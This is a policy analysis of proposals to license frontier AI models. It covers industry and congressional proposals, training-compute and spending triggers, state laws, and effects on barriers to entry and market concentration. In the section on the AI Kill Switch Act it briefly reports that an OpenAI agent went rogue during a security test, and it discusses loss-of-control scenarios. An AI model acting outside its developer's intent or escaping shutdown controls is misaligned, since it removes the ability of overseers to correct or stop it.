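# Licensing frontier AI models: effects on competition, lock-in and barriers to entry

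## What a license for frontier AI would require, and who has proposed one

A license for frontier AI would be an official permission that a company must hold before it trains or releases one of the most capable AI models. Congress has not enacted a licensing requirement. The idea gained support in Washington in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, urged senators to create an agency that could issue and revoke such licenses. It returned in June 2026, when Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, asked for rules like those that govern aircraft. Supporters believe some models could do irreversible damage, so someone must check them first. Critics believe a license would mainly protect the companies that already sell frontier models, and they note that leaders of those companies are among the people asking for it.

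A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the best in existence. Companies already selling such models are incumbents, and a company trying to start is an entrant. Most of the argument is about how a license would affect entrants, which is hard to discuss sensibly without first settling which proposals would create one. Some proposals described as licensing would not, and at least one comes close without using the term.

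### The power to refuse

People use the word "license" loosely. Senator Josh Hawley, who included a licensing regime in a 2023 framework for AI legislation, told Axios that it would be more like a disclosure scheme, with "some guardrails in order to get the license". Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, starts with a duty to register with a government body, which would then require certain practices during training and release. It is unclear from either description whether an official could still refuse a license to a developer that had filed every form, paid the fee and completed the tests.

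A license is official permission without which an activity is unlawful. The authority can refuse it, attach conditions to it or withdraw it. Registration, disclosure and voluntary testing are weaker. Registration requires a developer to notify an authority that has no power to refuse. Disclosure requires the developer to publish information, such as the results of safety tests. Under voluntary testing, which a June 2026 executive order set up for frontier models, the developer can decline to take part.

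A law can also fall between registration and licensing by letting developers release models without permission but giving an official the power to order a halt. A stop order binds the company, so this power has more force than registration. An overworked agency that does nothing keeps a model off the market under a license, but not under a stop-order power. That probably matters more to entrants than to incumbents, because a company with one product and a year of funding may not be able to wait out a slow agency the way a company with other products on sale can.

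### What an authority could license

Smith divides the making of a frontier model into three stages and notes that any of them could require a license. A developer first needs a data center full of specialized chips, which it often rents. It then trains the model and finally deploys it, either through a website or by posting the trained parameters for anyone to download, run and modify (an open-weight model). In Smith's example, Microsoft would hold a license for the data center, and OpenAI would apply for a second license to train a model there and a third to offer it to customers.

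A regulator could also combine the stages into a single license. It could grant the license before development starts and make the company keep to its conditions throughout, which comes close to licensing the company rather than any particular model. Or it could require a license only for release and then review how securely the company trained the model. Smith doubts that controls on release alone are enough, because a rival state could steal a dangerous model from a badly secured data center before anyone applied to release it.

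What is licensed determines who bears the risk of refusal and how much they could lose. A company refused a training license loses the time and work it spent preparing. A company refused a release license has also paid for the training run, which is the expensive part, and investors will presumably account for that risk when deciding whether to back an entrant. A data-center license applies first to the building's owner, though tenants may have only a few qualifying landlords to choose from.

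Several of the 2026 proposals would instead license the outside evaluators who examine a developer's safety work. These bills use the word "license" throughout, but they would not require any AI company to have one.

### Barriers to entry and lock-in

A barrier to entry is a cost or obstacle that keeps a new company out of a market or puts it at a disadvantage. Any license is a barrier in the trivial sense that applicants have to complete paperwork. It becomes a serious barrier when incumbents escaped the cost because they grew before the rule existed, or when they can spread it over far larger revenues.

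Lock-in occurs when suppliers, rules or technical methods are hard to replace even when better ones exist. Customers can get locked in to a supplier. A hospital that has built its software around one company's model must rewrite and retest much of it to switch, and if only three companies hold licenses, there may be no better supplier. Rules can get locked in because the people who benefit from them defend them. A company that has spent heavily on getting a license has a strong reason to oppose a cheaper one for the next applicant, even if it originally disliked the rule.

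The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a House bill now before Congress, defines a frontier model by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The threshold is 10^26 operations, and the responsible official may raise it but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less compute, the definition will not cover those models until Congress changes the law.

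Testing methods can become entrenched in the same way. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line reading of an OpenAI proposal with the same title, Khan (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology argues that whoever writes the tests for dangerous capabilities decides what counts as dangerous. Khan thinks this influence would outlast any particular statute. If the incumbents supply the methods, an entrant with a different kind of model may have to prove its safety on tests designed for the incumbents' models.

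### The proposals of 2023

Altman's request clearly passes the test, since an agency that issues and revokes licenses can refuse them. So does the plan that Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, published shortly afterwards. According to Axios, Microsoft wanted a new agency to license "highly capable" foundation models, the small number at or beyond the current frontier. Microsoft thought regulators should ideally decide who needs a license based on capability or specific risks, but it proposed computing power as a stand-in because nobody yet knew how to do that well.

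Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal included licensing for advanced models in their bipartisan framework the same year. Hawley compared the requirement to disclosure, which makes the proposal harder to classify, but officials can withhold a license if a company must meet certain conditions to get it. Hawley also worried about the effect on competition, saying that a regime only major corporations could satisfy would "defeat the purpose". Blumenthal said there was a way to make compliance possible for smaller companies but didn't say what it was.

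The industry was never united behind licensing. IBM warned that it would be "an enormous obstacle", and both IBM and Google preferred to rely on the expertise of existing agencies. Stability AI, which released open-weight models, feared requirements that only a handful of firms could meet. Paul Barrett of New York University suspected that once somebody wrote a specific bill, the companies would find that it was not quite right, a prediction that has held up well.

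### What the companies proposed in 2026

Three years later, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed requiring a government evaluation of the most capable models before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that already tests models by agreement with developers, would examine each model and recommend changes. It would not have the power OpenAI's chief executive had asked for, because its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

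The scheme fails this test in two ways. A negative finding is not binding, and permission is automatic if the agency does not finish its evaluation by the deadline. Khan concludes that the evaluation is not really a gate, and observes that the deadline makes the scheme weakest when the agency is busiest. Khan suggests replacing automatic permission with a time-limited extension.

The blueprint could still hurt entrants even though it stops short of a license. OpenAI states that the rules should reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law", but Khan replies that nothing in the text ensures this. The audits and evaluations would still add costs for start-ups trying to join the frontier, and how much they add depends on a threshold and a division of costs that OpenAI did not specify. The blueprint would also forbid federal agencies to use frontier systems that lack a recognized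 safety evaluation. An entrant still waiting for one could not sell to the federal government, a large customer, though it could lawfully sell to everyone else.

Anthropic's position is stronger and less settled than its publicity suggests. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified third parties would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. An aircraft maker needs a certificate before it can sell a new design, so the analogy suggests a license.

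The legislative framework that Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay is more tentative. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to publish their safety procedures and risk reports, and to engage an independent evaluator. On the power to stop a release, though, Anthropic offers a menu. An agency could act on any of four violations:

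- the company has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations;
- the evaluator was unqualified or had a stake in the result;
- the evaluator had too little time or access;
- the company's own assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe even with safeguards in place.

The remedies range from fines to a ban on releasing further models until the company fixes the problem. In extreme cases, they include limits on models already in use. One optional safeguard would require the agency to go to court for any remedy, and another would stop it from acting on its own assessment of risk.

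The answer to the test depends on which options Congress chooses. No version requires the developer to apply for permission and wait for a reply. The weakest options only let the agency sue, while the strongest let it forbid the next release by its own order, which for a company with a finished model is not very different from refusing a license. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes Amodei's agency as having the power, from its first day, to block a release. That fits the essay better than the framework, which suggests that policymakers could begin with a lighter approach.

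Altman has gone back to something like permission, but at the international level. In the *Financial Times*, as Axios summarizes it, he proposed a US-led forum modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programs. The forum would certify countries and companies, and those it turned down would risk losing access to frontier models and to markets. Losing market access is a penalty rather than a legal ban, so the certificate would amount to a license only where national law made it illegal to operate without one. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry-funded standards body that would start with voluntary reviews.

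### The bills in Congress

None of the three measures that have drawn the most attention would require a developer to get permission before training or releasing a model. The broadest is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on June 4, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *House of Representatives members released discussion draft*. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Act would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and submit to outside audits. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls it the best federal framework yet proposed but opposes passing it as written because it would override too many state laws. Bullock also objects that, although the government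 would license the auditors, the draft does not make clear what happens when an auditor finds a company's precautions inadequate.

The Great American AI Act was still a discussion draft when its frontier-model provisions moved into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported the bill's introduction on July 23. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives its number as H.R. 9925 and lists Trahan among the cosponsors. The bill is a useful case for applying the test because three of its provisions look like licensing at first glance.

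One bill forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file and a paid fee. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts. This is registration rather than licensing, because the bill gives the official who receives the statement no grounds for rejecting an applicant. The fine for failing to register is $10,000 a day.

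Another bill creates licenses that the Commerce Department can deny or revoke, but they go to "independent verification organizations" rather than AI developers. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must hire one of these organizations, which reports at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions are adequate. A developer pays penalties for failing to hire the evaluator, give it access or respond to its report, but the bill sets no such penalty for continuing to sell a model after a bad report.

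The emergency order is the closest thing to refusing a license. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order lasts 45 days at most, and a final one lasts 90 days unless the Secretary renews it based on new findings. Willful violation carries up to ten years in prison. At a hearing, the Secretary has the burden of showing that the evidence supports the order, whereas a license applicant normally has to show that it deserves a license.

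The FRONTIER Act would also make licensing harder to introduce by other routes. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in the areas it covers, including any requirement to obtain certification or "other approval" before training or releasing a model, if the purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk. Federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through the emergency order. A later Congress would have to undo these clauses to introduce a true license.

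The third measure, the AI Kill Switch Act, comes from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican. They announced it days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had gone rogue during a security test. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in a "loss-of-control scenario", which Rozen (2026), in *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers*, explains as a model taking a risky action that its developer did not intend. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) also describes a power for certain emergencies. Here again, the government could order a shutdown, but a company would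 not need permission to release a model.

By September 17, 2026, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of them, apparently the FRONTIER Act, would require transparency, incident reporting and outside audits from developers of advanced AI. States have also favored lighter rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding state bills won little support, while modest ones that match what the industry already does became law.

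### The safety case for a license

Amodei begins by conceding that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated products, and that the effects of a new technology are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. For those reasons, he writes, Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed statute would probably have imposed pointless duties while missing the real risks.

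On this account, the evidence changed when Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos Preview, showed that frontier models pose serious risks to cybersecurity, with possible consequences for banks, infrastructure and national security. Amodei thinks biological risks may come soon, and that models that act dangerously on their own may follow not long after. Cars, aircraft and drugs are also essential to the economy and can also kill large numbers of people if badly designed, and governments do not let manufacturers alone decide whether to sell them. Amodei adds that the most powerful systems may one day be more like nuclear materials than aircraft, and would then need stricter rules.

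The usual alternative to checking models beforehand is liability, under which companies release what they choose and pay for the harm they cause. Smith reports that support for licensing reflects a worry that some harms could be too severe to address only after they happen. Khan makes the same point in criticizing OpenAI's blueprint, arguing that a lawsuit after a biological attack does not undo the attack. The case for a license therefore depends mostly on harms being irreversible. It is much weaker for harms that money can repair, which is presumably why Anthropic confines its proposal to four risks.

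The argument also depends on tests that can tell a dangerous model from a safe one before release, which its proponents admit are far off. Smith wrote in 2024 that the science of evaluation was at an early stage, and that leading developers were still discovering what their models could do after releasing them. Anthropic acknowledges that a mature system of independent evaluators does not yet exist. Khan notes that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control. An agency with poor tests would refuse some safe models and approve some dangerous ones, and applicants would bear the full cost of the process either way.

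### Two objections

Critics argue that licensing would entrench incumbents by keeping new companies out. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security teams and government-relations staff that a complicated approval process requires, as Axios points out, while start-ups and open-source developers would find the process much harder. Critics also say that incumbents would help write the rules, and that the regulator could come to serve them rather than the public, which economists call regulatory capture.

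The scarcity objection is that licensing suits resources that only a limited number of people can use at once. Radio stations on the same frequency interfere with each other, so someone has to decide who broadcasts, but one person's copy of an AI model doesn't prevent others from using theirs. If anyone can download and share a model, there may also be no single party who could apply for a license or lose one.

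## Choosing which developers need a license

A licensing law needs a trigger, the test that decides which developers or models need a license. Proposals mostly base it on the compute used to train a model, what the model can do, what the training cost, or the size or spending of the company. A developer that the trigger leaves out faces no barrier from the license, so the choice of trigger probably matters more to entrants than anything else in the law.

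SB 53, California's law on frontier models, contains some sensible criteria for choosing which developers to cover. Officials who review its definitions each year must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how complicated that judgment is, and whether outsiders can verify it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New entrants need the advance notice most, since they can't budget for a license without knowing whether they will need one.

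### Training compute

A compute threshold lets developers know in advance whether they will need a license, because they know roughly how many chips they will use and for how long. An auditor can check the calculation. According to Caputo (2025), when most progress came from bigger training runs, compute also let regulators roughly predict a model's abilities and kept the burden on large companies. Caputo sees growing evidence that this period is ending.

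Counting the operations is difficult because developers train on text that other models generate, restart runs that crash and abandon versions that don't work. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, ask which of these operations should count, and expect different states to give different answers. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count nearly everything and require an itemized report, because developers could otherwise move work into whatever activity the rules exempt. But an inexperienced entrant's failed attempts would then count toward its total.

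Most American laws and bills set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The figure comes from an executive order President Biden issued in 2023, when no model on the market had reached that level. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), the first model to pass it was Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, in February 2025. The article cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that about 30 notable models will be above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The highest current estimate from Our World in Data is about 9.4 × 10^26, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. About half of the notable models in the underlying database, including many of the newest, have no estimate, so a regulator that could not inspect developers' records would depend on what they chose to report.

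On those projections, the trigger will soon cover far too many models, but Anthropic's figures suggest that it covers too few. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the company's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. In the forum post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that this count includes the later stages of training, and a commenter there points out that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed 10^26. A license triggered at that threshold would therefore cover GPT-6 Astra and miss most of the year's Claude models.

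A licensing threshold based on training compute could hurt new entrants. Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors, and a new company presumably lacks its methods. The new company would have to use more compute to reach the same capability, so it might need a license for a model that an incumbent could build without one.

*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese-language article from 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs can miss capable models if used on its own. He pointed to the 10^25 threshold in Anthropic's own framework. Incumbents do not often ask for rules that affect them more than their competitors, but McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers.

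A developer can also stay under a compute threshold by getting more out of a small model. It can train the model to imitate a larger one (distillation) or let it work longer on each question. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They think it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold.

### What happens as algorithms improve

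A law could require a license for models trained with at least 10^26 operations, on the grounds that models of that size are dangerous. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year, so a developer could reach the same capability a year later with about a sixth of the compute and fall below the threshold. But the compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data, and continued growth would bring more models above the threshold.

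| | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations needed for the same capability | 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Trigger that rises with typical training compute | 10^26 | 4.3 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^27 |

If the licensing threshold stays at 10^26 FLOP, a company that copies the original capability a year later won't need a license, because training will take less compute by then. This helps the imitator but weakens safety, since its model is just as dangerous. A company trying to overtake the incumbents would put more pressure on them, but it is also more likely to need a license. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP would cover imitators for only about fifteen months, after which the original capability would take less compute than that to train.

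A fixed capability trigger would keep covering the model, however little compute it took. After two years it would cover organizations with a thirty-sixth of the original developer's compute, which could include university laboratories and ordinary start-ups. The legislature therefore has to decide whether to license the most advanced models of the day or every model above a certain level of danger. Many proposals don't choose, which may be because both options cover the same models in the first year.

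The sixfold figure is an estimated average, and progress may be faster for some capabilities than others. Even at threefold a year, the compute needed would fall by nearly 90 percent in two years. Officials can only raise the FRONTIER Act's threshold, so it could keep up with the growth in training runs but not with the fall in the compute needed.

### Measured capability

Evaluators can measure a dangerous capability by asking novices to simulate the steps in a biological attack, some with the model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates shows how much the model helps. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes such tests. A law could require a license for any model that helps by more than a set amount.

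A trigger based on a model's capabilities is much closer to the license's purpose, but nobody can test a model before it is trained, and Ball and Ramakrishnan note that capabilities are hardest to determine during training. Such a trigger can work for a license to release a model. It would hardly work for a license to train one, because an entrant would learn whether it needed the license only after paying for the training run.

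Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if finding a dangerous capability subjects a company to licensing, the company has a reason not to look for one, even though the public currently learns much of what it knows about these dangers from developers. A regulator could require every developer to run the tests, but then even those whose models turn out to be harmless would have to pay for them.

A general capability score would take less work to apply than a separate test for each danger. Epoch AI's *capabilities index* puts models on a common scale, on which the frontier advances each year by about the distance between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no such scale has even units, so a one-point gain needn't mean the same improvement everywhere on the scale. Officials could still set a cutoff, since a license only has to separate models above it from models below,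 but they would have no principled way to decide how far to move it each year.

OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested using a more technical measure, pretraining loss, to set limits on AI development. It shows how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. As a licensing trigger, it would have some of the same problems as compute. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cites figures from Kaplan's post in which three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index because of differences in the later stages of training.

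The European Union considers both compute and capability. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, but a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. This lets an entrant with a harmless model avoid the designation if it can prove its case. But because models are compared with the frontier, a capability can stop counting as advanced when newer models surpass it, even though it is no safer than before. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to go further than the EU and have CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, write a capability-based definition and update it regularly.

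### Training cost

A cost trigger applies when a developer spends more than a set amount on training a model. Money is easier to audit than operations, particularly when a developer buys services from another company and can't see how much compute those services used. The sponsors of SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, added a $100 million cost floor to its compute trigger. They did so because critics feared that cheaper chips would bring ordinary models past 10^26 operations, as Ball and Ramakrishnan explain.

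The most obvious way for developers to avoid a cost threshold is creative accounting. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported spending less than $6 million on its V3 model. According to Casper and colleagues, that figure left out the cost of R1, a stronger model that V3 learned from. They would count the cost of such a teacher model but exempt work that only makes a model safer, so that testing for dangers doesn't move a developer closer to the threshold.

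SB 1047 covered only models that passed both a cost threshold and a compute threshold, so a developer could avoid it by staying under either one. Casper and colleagues recommend separate thresholds, with a model covered if it passes either, because developers can trade cost and compute for each other. For example, a developer can save money by generating training data with a machine instead of paying people to write it, but generating it takes a lot of compute. Separate thresholds are harder to evade but cover more companies, so a legislature worried about barriers to entry may reasonably prefer SB 1047's version despite the loophole.

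A threshold based on actual spending could also reach a start-up before an incumbent, because an incumbent that owns its data centers may pay less for the same training run than a start-up that rents them. Officials could avoid this by valuing everyone's compute at one market price, but better algorithms would still lower the cost of reaching a given capability. On the sixfold estimate, a capability that costs $100 million today would cost about $17 million in a year, even if chips got no cheaper.

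### The size or spending of the company

Dean Ball, who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School think that regulators should focus on the large companies that build AI models instead of trying to pick out dangerous models. Their sample trigger covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current year. The duties they consider range from publishing safety information to something like the operating licenses of nuclear plants, but they don't say that these companies should need a license.

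Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with banking and medicine. A drug changes little once a manufacturer has shipped it, so the government approves drugs one at a time. A bank's products change constantly, and a failure inside the bank can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank. They think frontier AI is much more like banking, because developers keep modifying their models and connecting them to other software. If the duties apply to the company, nobody has to decide when a modified model becomes a new one.

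Some dangers also have little to do with any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems. It might run hundreds of small models together, none of which would need a license on its own. Or it might create a danger by combining a powerful model that contains no information about biological weapons with a weak one that does. Licensing each model would miss these cases, but a license for the company could include conditions on security and internal use.

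A developer's obvious way to evade a spending trigger is to split into two companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that courts and banking regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that there are so few frontier developers that a sham split would be easy to notice. This seems right, at least for companies under common ownership, but it is less clear what a regulator should do about independent companies that each build part of a system.

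Another objection is that if dangerous capabilities become cheap, companies spending far less than $1 billion will have them, and a spending trigger will miss all of those companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and admit they have no very good answer for models behind the frontier, though they think the largest developers would still need special rules. The efficiency example suggests the problem could arise within a couple of years. The objection is stronger against a license than against a reporting duty, because a license is supposed to stop a dangerous model before anyone can use it.

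Spending still looks like the best of the four triggers for a license required before training. A company can predict when it will cross the threshold, and an auditor can check the company's spending without defining training. But the license might then have to cover the whole company, in which case an entrant refused one would lose every product at once.

Revenue is a poorer measure of size, at least for a new company. A start-up can raise several billion dollars and train a frontier model before it has sold anything. A revenue trigger would exempt the start-up, which helps it but leaves a model as powerful as the incumbents' unlicensed. Anthropic's framework addresses this by covering developers with either high AI revenue or high AI spending.

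### The thresholds in state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes them as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so none of them requires a license. But they do show how legislators have defined which developers to cover.

| Law | Which models | Which companies | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
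| California SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | No size test | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Strictest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Enacted in 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | California's revenue test, after amendments in March 2026 | Enacted |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 operations | Strictest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Enacted |

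In deciding which developers to cover, the states have moved from the cost of the model toward the size of the company. New York's law originally included a $100 million floor for compute costs and covered distilled models, but the March amendments removed both. This made the three laws easier to comply with together, but it also removed New York's way of dealing with distillation, one of the simplest ways around a compute threshold.

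Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the Illinois law gives some duties to any developer past the compute threshold and more to those with over $500 million in revenue. Akerman, another law firm, estimates that the law reaches perhaps a dozen companies and describes everyone else as exempt, which slightly overstates the exemption. In California, a smaller developer past the threshold must publish basic information about its model and report serious safety incidents, while a large one must also publish and follow a full safety framework. A license is harder to divide this way, because a company either has permission or doesn't.

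All three laws consider a developer's revenue only if its model passes the compute threshold. A company with billions in revenue could therefore release a very capable model, trained with slightly fewer than 10^26 operations, and have no obligations for it under these laws. California's legislature seems to have expected this kind of problem, since it wrote into SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models that are not at the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. State officials must recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them, whereas the European Commission can amend its own thresholds.

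### Whether a high trigger spares small firms

Supporters of licensing often argue that it will not entrench large companies if the threshold is high enough. If only companies that spend $1 billion a year need a license, the start-ups that critics worry about will never have to apply. LawAI, a legal research group, similarly argues that lawmakers can worry less about limiting innovation in frontier development, where a few large companies receive large, stable investments, than in markets full of small start-ups.

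The reply works for most small companies. A firm that builds a medical chatbot on someone else's model falls far below these thresholds. But critics mainly fear that nobody will be able to challenge OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A challenger would cross the threshold just as it started to compete seriously, and its investors would know this from the beginning. The threshold still helps by delaying the barrier until the company has more money and staff, though how much it helps depends on what the license costs. The small number of frontier developers today is also a weak reason to worry less about entry, since critics fear that the license would keep that number small.

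Some companies may choose not to cross a licensing threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect developers to exploit uncertainty about what counts as training compute to keep models just below it, which would force regulators to spend time auditing them. A company could also keep its research budget just below a spending threshold, although it would have to do less research. Anthropic attributes its low compute to better algorithms and is asking for a lower threshold, so its disclosure isn't evidence of this behavior. If developers bunched below the threshold, licensed incumbents would face less competition at the top of the market, even though many small firms would still appear in the statistics.

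A company can also enter the market by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. If a start-up fine-tunes a model that an incumbent trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, the result appears to be a frontier model under SB 53, which counts the original training run together with later modifications. The start-up probably isn't a frontier developer, because that definition depends on how much computing power "the person has used", and the start-up has used very little. A licensing law without this distinction could require licenses from thousands of companies that had barely changed an existing model.

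Exempting all fine-tuning would be a mistake too, because modest further training can substantially change what a capable model does. Casper and colleagues would generally not count the compute used to train free models that a developer obtains from others, but they suggest counting it if the same developer released the model within, say, the previous six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model and restart the count. SB 1047 had a second threshold for further development of a model it already covered, which would have exempted light modifications. A licensing law would need a similar threshold and would also have to specify whether the incumbent's license still covers a model after a customer has altered it.

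## Estimating what a license adds to the cost of entry

A license keeps out only the companies that expect a profit without it and a loss with it. Most companies will never build a frontier model, whatever the law says, because they can't raise the money. A few are rich enough to enter even if the license is slow and expensive. To estimate how many companies a license would keep out, a legislator needs to know what entry costs today and how much the license would add.

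### What keeps entrants out today

Compute is the largest obstacle to entry. Anthropic's compute bill was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Part of that pays for answering customers' requests, which a company without customers doesn't have to do. But *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic has signed compute contracts worth $630 billion and can't cancel about 70 percent of them. An entrant that wants comparable capacity may have to make similar commitments before it has sold anything.

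Estimates of the cost of a single training run vary widely. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI data in which the most expensive run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) uses a scenario model to estimate that a frontier run costs about $1.5 billion in 2026 and will cost at least $18 billion by 2030. Epoch AI's figure includes only each run's share of the hardware cost, which probably explains some of the gap.

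The final training run is also a small part of the cost. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only about a tenth of it on the final runs for models it released. The rest went to experiments, machine-generated training data and unreleased models. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, spent $216 million and $141 million over comparable periods, so a company can build a respectable model behind the frontier for about 3 or 4 percent of what OpenAI spent. Followers may be able to skip experiments that the leaders had to run, though Denain and Wu found evidence of this at MiniMax but not at Z.ai.

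Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, although Anthropic's and OpenAI's compute was growing faster than the total. An entrant's problem is mostly paying for chips. Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments when it filed to go public, after raising $65 billion in a single round in May.

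Skilled staff are expensive too. A 2024 study by Epoch AI attributed 29 to 49 percent of the cost of developing a frontier model to research staff. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its employees $6 billion in stock in 2025. That is about $1.5 million for each person on staff at the end of the year. An entrant has to compete with such pay because many of the people it needs already work for an incumbent.

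Data and distribution favor companies that already have users. According to Bruegel's *Why artificial intelligence is creating fundamental challenges for competition policy* (2024), start-ups may be unable to afford copyright licenses for training data, while large technology companies can put a model into products people already use. Many start-ups therefore give a large company access to their models in exchange for chips and customers, even as they compete with that company's own models. Distribution seems the easiest of these barriers to overcome, at least with a very good product. Anthropic had 950 business customers paying more than $100,000 a year in September 2025 and reported 11,900 in its 2026 filing.

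### How concentrated the market is

Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the market for the most capable models tends toward natural monopoly, in which one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several can. A company's average cost falls as it grows, because most of the expense is in training the model and little is in serving each additional customer. A single model can also plan holidays and check code, so one company can serve both markets more cheaply than two companies building separate models. Early entrants also get the first pick of scarce data, chips and researchers. Vipra and Korinek expect intense competition behind the frontier, where training is cheaper and more engineers know how to do it.

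The spending figures fit this argument fairly well. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic receives 55 percent of what businesses pay to connect their own software to AI models, OpenAI 31 percent and Google 9 percent. A year earlier the shares were 40, 27 and 21 percent. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, so it has an interest in figures that favor the company. It also finds that open-source models account for 19 percent of usage and 4 percent of spending, which suggests that an entrant can attract many users with a free model and still earn very little.

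Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of every company's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. In Menlo's data, the three largest companies' shares alone give a score of 4,067, up from 2,770 a year earlier. But Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates only about 1,150 for the use of frontier models, roughly what nine equal-sized companies would score. Akimitsu finds more concentration further up the supply chain. Advanced chip packaging scores 8,100, and a single company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

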